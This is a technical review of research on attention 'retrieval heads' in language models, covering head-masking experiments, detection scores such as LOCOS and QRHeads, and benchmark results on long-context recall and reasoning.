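A fairer control would mask heads that copy just as often but at other steps, or choose the heads before the model has determined its next token. If masking the per-step set still did more damage, that would be evidence for the researchers' view. The current experiment confirms that copying heads matter when they copy, but doesn't show how much of their work other heads could do.

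### Are the heads enough?

Some of the evidence on whether retrieval heads are enough for recall comes from attempts to save memory. DuoAttention, introduced by Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues in 2024, keeps the full KV cache only for retrieval heads. The other heads, called streaming heads, mainly deal with nearby text. If a model still finds needles under this restriction, the retrieval heads are enough for reading distant text, but not necessarily for recall as a whole, because the streaming heads still run and may prepare what the retrieval heads read.

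In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found that one attention head can prepare information for another to retrieve. Suppose the input lists words and numbers, one pair per line, and the model has to give the number for "scallops". A *gather head* first stores each word and its number at the line break that ends their line. Later, an *aggregate head* finds the line break that matches the question and extracts the number from it.

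The copying detector would miss both kinds of head in this example because the gather head works before the answer begins and the aggregate head attends to a line break.

With 20 pairs in the list, Llama-3.1-8B answered 85.6% of questions correctly. Removing one gather head reduced this to 76%, and removing one aggregate head reduced it to 62%. Removing a single head has a visible effect here, unlike in Bayram's tests, perhaps because the task is hard enough that even the intact model makes mistakes.

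Bick and colleagues also cut the model down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two of those. The reduced model still scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which it must give the letter of the right answer. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25%, the level of random guessing. The two heads are therefore enough for the last stage of this task, but only after 16 complete layers, which contain 512 other heads.

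Wu and colleagues call full attention crucial for long-context retrieval. They point out that the first version of Mistral-7B, which attended only to a sliding window of recent text, failed the needle test, while the second, with full attention, passed. The 2025 version of their paper also includes Jamba, a hybrid model that combines a few attention layers with state-space layers. State-space layers have no KV cache and compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary, which makes exact recall difficult. Masking Jamba's retrieval heads hurt needle performance more than masking random heads. So a model does not need full attention in every layer, but the attention it has seems to matter a great deal for recall.

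Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, tested how few attention heads a model needs. They removed the heads of Llama-3.2-1B one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a list. They kept only the heads whose removal hurt performance most, replaced the rest with state-space components, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original model.

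| Attention heads kept (of 512) | Share of original score on retrieval-heavy tasks | Accuracy on list lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 99.3% |

Ten heads, 2% of the total, recovered 95% of the original score. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ten of 336 heads recovered 96%. The choice of heads mattered more than their number, since a version of Llama that kept all 96 heads in three evenly spaced layers recovered only 82%.

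This is the best evidence that a few heads can account for most of the recall, but it comes from models with under three billion parameters. The researchers also chose the heads by testing the effect of removing them, not with the copying detector. The retrieval-heavy tasks include MMLU and school mathematics, so the 95% does not measure long-context recall alone.

The ten heads don't work alone either, since the other 502 have trained replacements. Bick and colleagues found that some of these replacements also help with retrieval. When they kept 20 attention heads but shrank the state-space summary from 64 dimensions to 4, accuracy on list lookup fell from 99.3% to 72.6%.

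## Answers that are not copied: do the same heads account for them?

In a needle test, the model can answer by repeating the needle. Many real questions about a document need more than that, such as a calculation or an inference from several passages. Wu and colleagues argue that retrieval heads matter for these questions too. They tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, again by masking the heads with the highest retrieval scores.

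### Question answering and reasoning

Their first test is still close to copying. The researchers took paragraphs from recent news articles, so that the model couldn't know the answers from training, and had GPT-4 write the questions. Mistral's F1 score was 55.7 with no heads masked, 47.5 with the top 50 masked and 32.3 with the top 100 masked. Masking the same numbers of random heads left it at 56.7 and 55.4. The paper reports drops of 9.2 and 23.1 because it compares against random masking. The heads clearly matter here, although the model kept more than half of its score without the 100 heads that copy best, about a tenth of all its heads.

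The next tests involve reasoning. GSM8K has school math problems, and MuSiQue has questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers ran each test twice, once with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning first, and once with the model answering directly.

| Test | Answer | No masking | Top 50 / 100 retrieval heads masked | 50 / 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
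| GSM8K | chain of thought | 45.1 | 22.1 / 2.0 | 34.4 / 21.3 |
| GSM8K | direct | 2.5 | 1.8 / 2.3 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| MMLU | chain of thought | 43.6 | 26.1 / 24.8 | 37.6 / 29.3 |
| MMLU | direct | 57.0 | 57.2 / 54.0 | 55.6 / 54.2 |
| MuSiQue | chain of thought | 11.4 | 9.3 / 9.9 | 14.2 / 11.3 |
| MuSiQue | direct | 17.2 | 16.0 / 14.6 | 14.9 / 12.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that chain of thought needs retrieval heads because each step refers back to the problem, while direct answers rely mainly on stored knowledge. The GSM8K results with chain of thought support the first claim, but removing 100 random heads also halves the score, so some of the damage is not specific to retrieval heads. The direct GSM8K answers are almost no evidence either way, because a score of 2.5 can hardly fall. MMLU is better evidence for the claim about direct answers, which stay well above the 25% expected from guessing.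 MuSiQue should need retrieval the most, and its score barely changes, but the model does so badly on it that this is weak evidence.

Chain of thought may also suffer more because its answers are longer, and one mistake anywhere can spoil the result. Not all the mistakes are failures of retrieval. In one of the paper's examples, the masked model has to add up the cost of shorts, pants and shoes. It leaves out the shoes, as the paper's explanation predicts, but it also miscalculates three times $16.50 as $59.10.

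The 2025 version of the paper gives two examples of paraphrasing but no scores. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model paraphrases a sentence about the "Whispering Forest of Lunthera" as near-nonsense about the "Lunthara Woods", while with random heads masked it still produces a sensible paraphrase. But a good paraphrase keeps the names and many other words from the original, so heads that only copy would also help with paraphrasing.

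### Reading one word and writing another

Gema and colleagues developed Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) to find the heads that the copying detector misses when the answer isn't a copy of what the head reads. LOCOS measures how far each head's output pushes the model towards the right answer.

The score builds on a_j · W_O v_j, a head's output from an earlier token j. The model also has a vector u_y for every token y in its vocabulary, and y becomes more likely as the final hidden state lines up with u_y. LOCOS combines the two:

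φ_j = u_y · (a_j W_O v_j)

where y is the correct answer token. In the "Yuki" example, φ is about zero for the head that attends more to "Eiffel Tower" and 1.3 for the one that attends less.

The detector then sums φ over the needle and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. In a made-up example, a needle of 12 tokens contributes 4.7, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores about 4.5. The subtraction screens out heads that promote the answer whichever tokens they attend to, perhaps because the answer is a common word.

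Gema and colleagues tested the heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the needle share few words. For example, the needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question might ask which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki to connect the two, but a head could then copy "Yuki" from the needle. "Non-literal" therefore describes the link between question and needle better than it describes the answer.

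To mask a head, the researchers replaced its query with an average one, so that where it attended no longer depended on the question. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads masked, scored by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer:

| How the researchers chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No masking | 0.401 |
| Copying detector, run on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Copying detector, run on needle tests | 0.292 |
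| LOCOS with attention only | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Masking random heads never took the score below 0.358. Masking LOCOS heads brought it close to zero in five of the six models in the study, and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B. With the LOCOS heads masked, the models could still name the country a city belongs to and do simple sums, so these heads seem to matter for using the input rather than for answering in general.

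The heads found by the copying detector evidently account for some of the performance on NoLiMa, but far from all of it. Gema and colleagues also report that the top head's retrieval score falls from 0.97 on needle tests to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Part of that fall may be an artefact of the scoring. If they kept the original formula, which divides by the length of the needle, a head that perfectly copied a two-token name from a 12-token needle would score only 0.17.

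### How much comes from measuring the output?

The attention-only version in the table keeps the comparison between needle and other text but ignores the head's output. It accounts for about half the gap between the copying detector and LOCOS in Qwen3-8B. Much of the copying detector's shortfall therefore comes from requiring the attended word to match the generated one, a requirement that a detector can drop without measuring output.

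In two other models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the attention-only version did about as well as LOCOS. In Gemma-3-27B it did better. Masking 20 of the heads it selected reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. One possible reason is that LOCOS treats a head's output as if it went straight to the final layer, although later layers may transform it. Gema and colleagues tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that approximates the effect of the later layers. The correction closed much of the gap when they masked many heads but made the top of the ranking worse, so the exception remains unexplained.

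This test may also be circular. LOCOS picks heads that make the right answer more likely, so removing them should make that answer less likely, whether or not they retrieve anything. As a control, the researchers masked the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as heads that support the answer from outside the needle. Performance stayed near normal.

This control is weaker than it looks, because a head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and pushes *against* the right answer, as the paper's derivation shows. Masking such a head shouldn't make the model do worse. A better control would mask heads that support the answer just as strongly but draw that support from all over the text. The intact performance on general knowledge and arithmetic is more convincing, because masking heads that merely boosted correct answers should have hurt performance there too.

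The evidence suggests a large overlap between the heads used for copied and non-copied answers. Masking the LOCOS heads also lowered scores on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa. On longer tasks, neither detector's heads consistently do more harm when masked. In Qwen3-8B, masking 50 LOCOS heads cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model has to work out, for instance, where a football is after several people have carried it. But in both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B, masking the copying detector's heads did more harm on MuSiQue. On BABILong, masking the copying detector's heads slightly improved accuracy in three models.

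### Finding the passage before answering

Zhang and colleagues scored each head by how strongly it attends from the question to the relevant passage before the model begins its answer. They call the top scorers query-focused retrieval heads, or QRHeads, and found them using just 70 questions about long chat histories.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 QRHeads are among the copying detector's top 32, although the overlap rises to 32 of the top 64. Masking the 32 QRHeads made the model fail almost completely on needle tests. Masking the top 32 copying heads hurt performance much less, even though the copying detector had used needle tests to find them. So even verbatim recall seems to depend heavily on heads that the copying detector ranks low.

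*DySCO* (2026), which builds on this work, describes QRHeads as performing semantic lookup rather than exact copying. The score alone can't establish that, because a question and the passage that answers it often share words, and a head could score high by matching them.

Zhang and colleagues also used the heads' attention to find relevant passages. On the chat histories, the ten passages that Llama-3.1-8B's QRHeads ranked highest included 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3% for an existing method that uses all heads. Li and colleagues found a similarly modest gap when they ranked document pages with Qwen3-VL-8B, where the top-ranked page was right 64.7% of the time with selected heads and 61.8% with all of them. Selecting heads helps, but apparently more than a few heads carry information about where the answer is. The best heads to use may also change as the model writes. *Retrieval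 Heads are Dynamic* reports better document retrieval with heads chosen for the current step than with a fixed set.

Li and colleagues found that masking the heads they studied both while the model processed the input and while it answered did far more damage than masking them only while it answered. This suggests that experiments that mask such heads only during the answer understate how much a model relies on them.

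Masking the detected heads at both stages cut Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMLongBench-Doc, a test with long illustrated documents, from 48.2% to 5.7%, and its score on a similar test with slides from 71.2% to 8.9%. Masking random heads also lowered the scores, to 32.2% and 52.6%. On image needles, accuracy fell from 55% to 36% with random heads masked, to 23% with random heads from the same layers as the detected ones, and to zero with the detected heads.

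A more targeted experiment left the heads running and blocked only their attention from the question and answer to the evidence. Accuracy on text needles still fell from 100% to 21%. This is good reason to think that accuracy depends on the information these heads take from the evidence, rather than on something else they do.

Direct answers also became less accurate in this study, unlike in Wu and colleagues' tests. Across four visual reasoning benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 24 points for direct answers and 39 for chain of thought. The effect probably depends on whether the model needs the input to answer. A model can often answer an MMLU question from memory, but it has to use the image to answer a question about a diagram.

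### Heads that both point and write

If a head can do well on attention but poorly on output, or the reverse, the heads that matter most might be those that do well on both. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, tested this in four vision-language models with questions such as whether the image with a sofa also contains a bottle. *Pointer heads* attend most to the right image. To find *writer heads*, the researchers trained a small network on each head's output and checked whether it could identify the right image from that alone.

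Fewer than half of the top 100 heads (35 to 47) were on both lists, though chance would predict only about nine in a model with 1,152 heads. The researchers then masked up to 30 heads at a time while the model processed the question, and left them active while it generated the answer. Masking heads that were on both lists had the most consistent effect. Masking pointer-only heads had a smaller effect, and masking writer-only heads hardly differed from masking random heads.

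The result for writer-only heads is a reminder that a head's output can contain the information without the rest of the model using it, so being able to read something off a head is weak evidence that the head matters. "Writing" here also differs from what LOCOS measures, which is a direct push towards the answer. The advantage of the shared heads is harder to interpret, because heads on both lists may be stronger pointers than heads on only one.

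### Training a model against its masked copy

The researchers behind *From Interpretability to Performance* used the copying detector's heads to improve models. Their method, RetMask, has a model and a copy with its retrieval heads masked respond to the same prompts, and then trains the model to prefer its own responses. For comparison, they also made a copy with random heads masked. These are Llama-3.1-8B's scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens:

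| Task | Before training | RetMask | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 95.13 | 95.44 | 96.38 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 58.58 | 59.71 | 59.29 |
| Writing with citations | 3.09 | 5.25 | 3.88 |
| Re-ranking passages | 13.73 | 18.16 | 10.79 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.80 | 84.92 | 83.52 |
| Questions on long documents | 42.69 | 43.84 | 41.32 |
| Summarisation | 27.81 | 33.45 | 34.10 |
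| Average | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.04 |

The average rises by 2.28 points, but the largest contribution comes from summarisation, which improves just as much with random heads. The benefit specific to retrieval heads is about 1.6 points, nearly two thirds of it from re-ranking. Recall was already close to its ceiling. The citation score rises by 70%, but from a very low starting point.

Re-ranking requires the model to compare passages and order them, so this is some indirect evidence that heads identified by their copying behavior help with more than copying. However, the training prompts averaged only 64 tokens, and the masked model's responses may have been worse in many ways unrelated to retrieval.

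The gains were smaller in Qwen3-8B, where random masking scored slightly higher than RetMask at 128,000 tokens (45.86 versus 45.62). The researchers attribute this to Qwen's retrieval scores being spread over more heads, so the rest can compensate when the top ones are missing. That fits the redundancy in the needle tests, but the comparison covers only four models.

### Finding a fact and using it

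A model may retrieve all the information it needs and still give the wrong answer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short problems. They asked the model to recite the problem word for word in one run and to solve it in another.

With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without the extra text, but its answer accuracy was 24.2% lower. In one example problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 blank spaces, the model repeats all of this, calculates that x2 is 100, and then outputs that x3 can't be found because x2 is unknown.

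The size of the effect varies a lot by model and task. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while Claude 3.5 lost 68 on MMLU.

Because reciting and solving were separate runs, the results don't prove that the model retrieved the information while solving the problem. Its retrieval heads might work less well when the task is to calculate than when it is to copy. Du and colleagues partly address this by masking all the irrelevant tokens, so that the model could attend only to the information and the question. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount, so distraction can't be the whole explanation. However, the information was still thousands of positions away, which may affect how well the heads read it.

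The copying detector would miss this kind of failure, because a model's heads can get full retrieval scores when it recites a problem perfectly, even if it then fails to solve it. Since the model can recite text that it fails to use, Du and colleagues have it first recite the relevant text and then solve the problem from a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, this improved GPT-4o's already high score by up to 4%.
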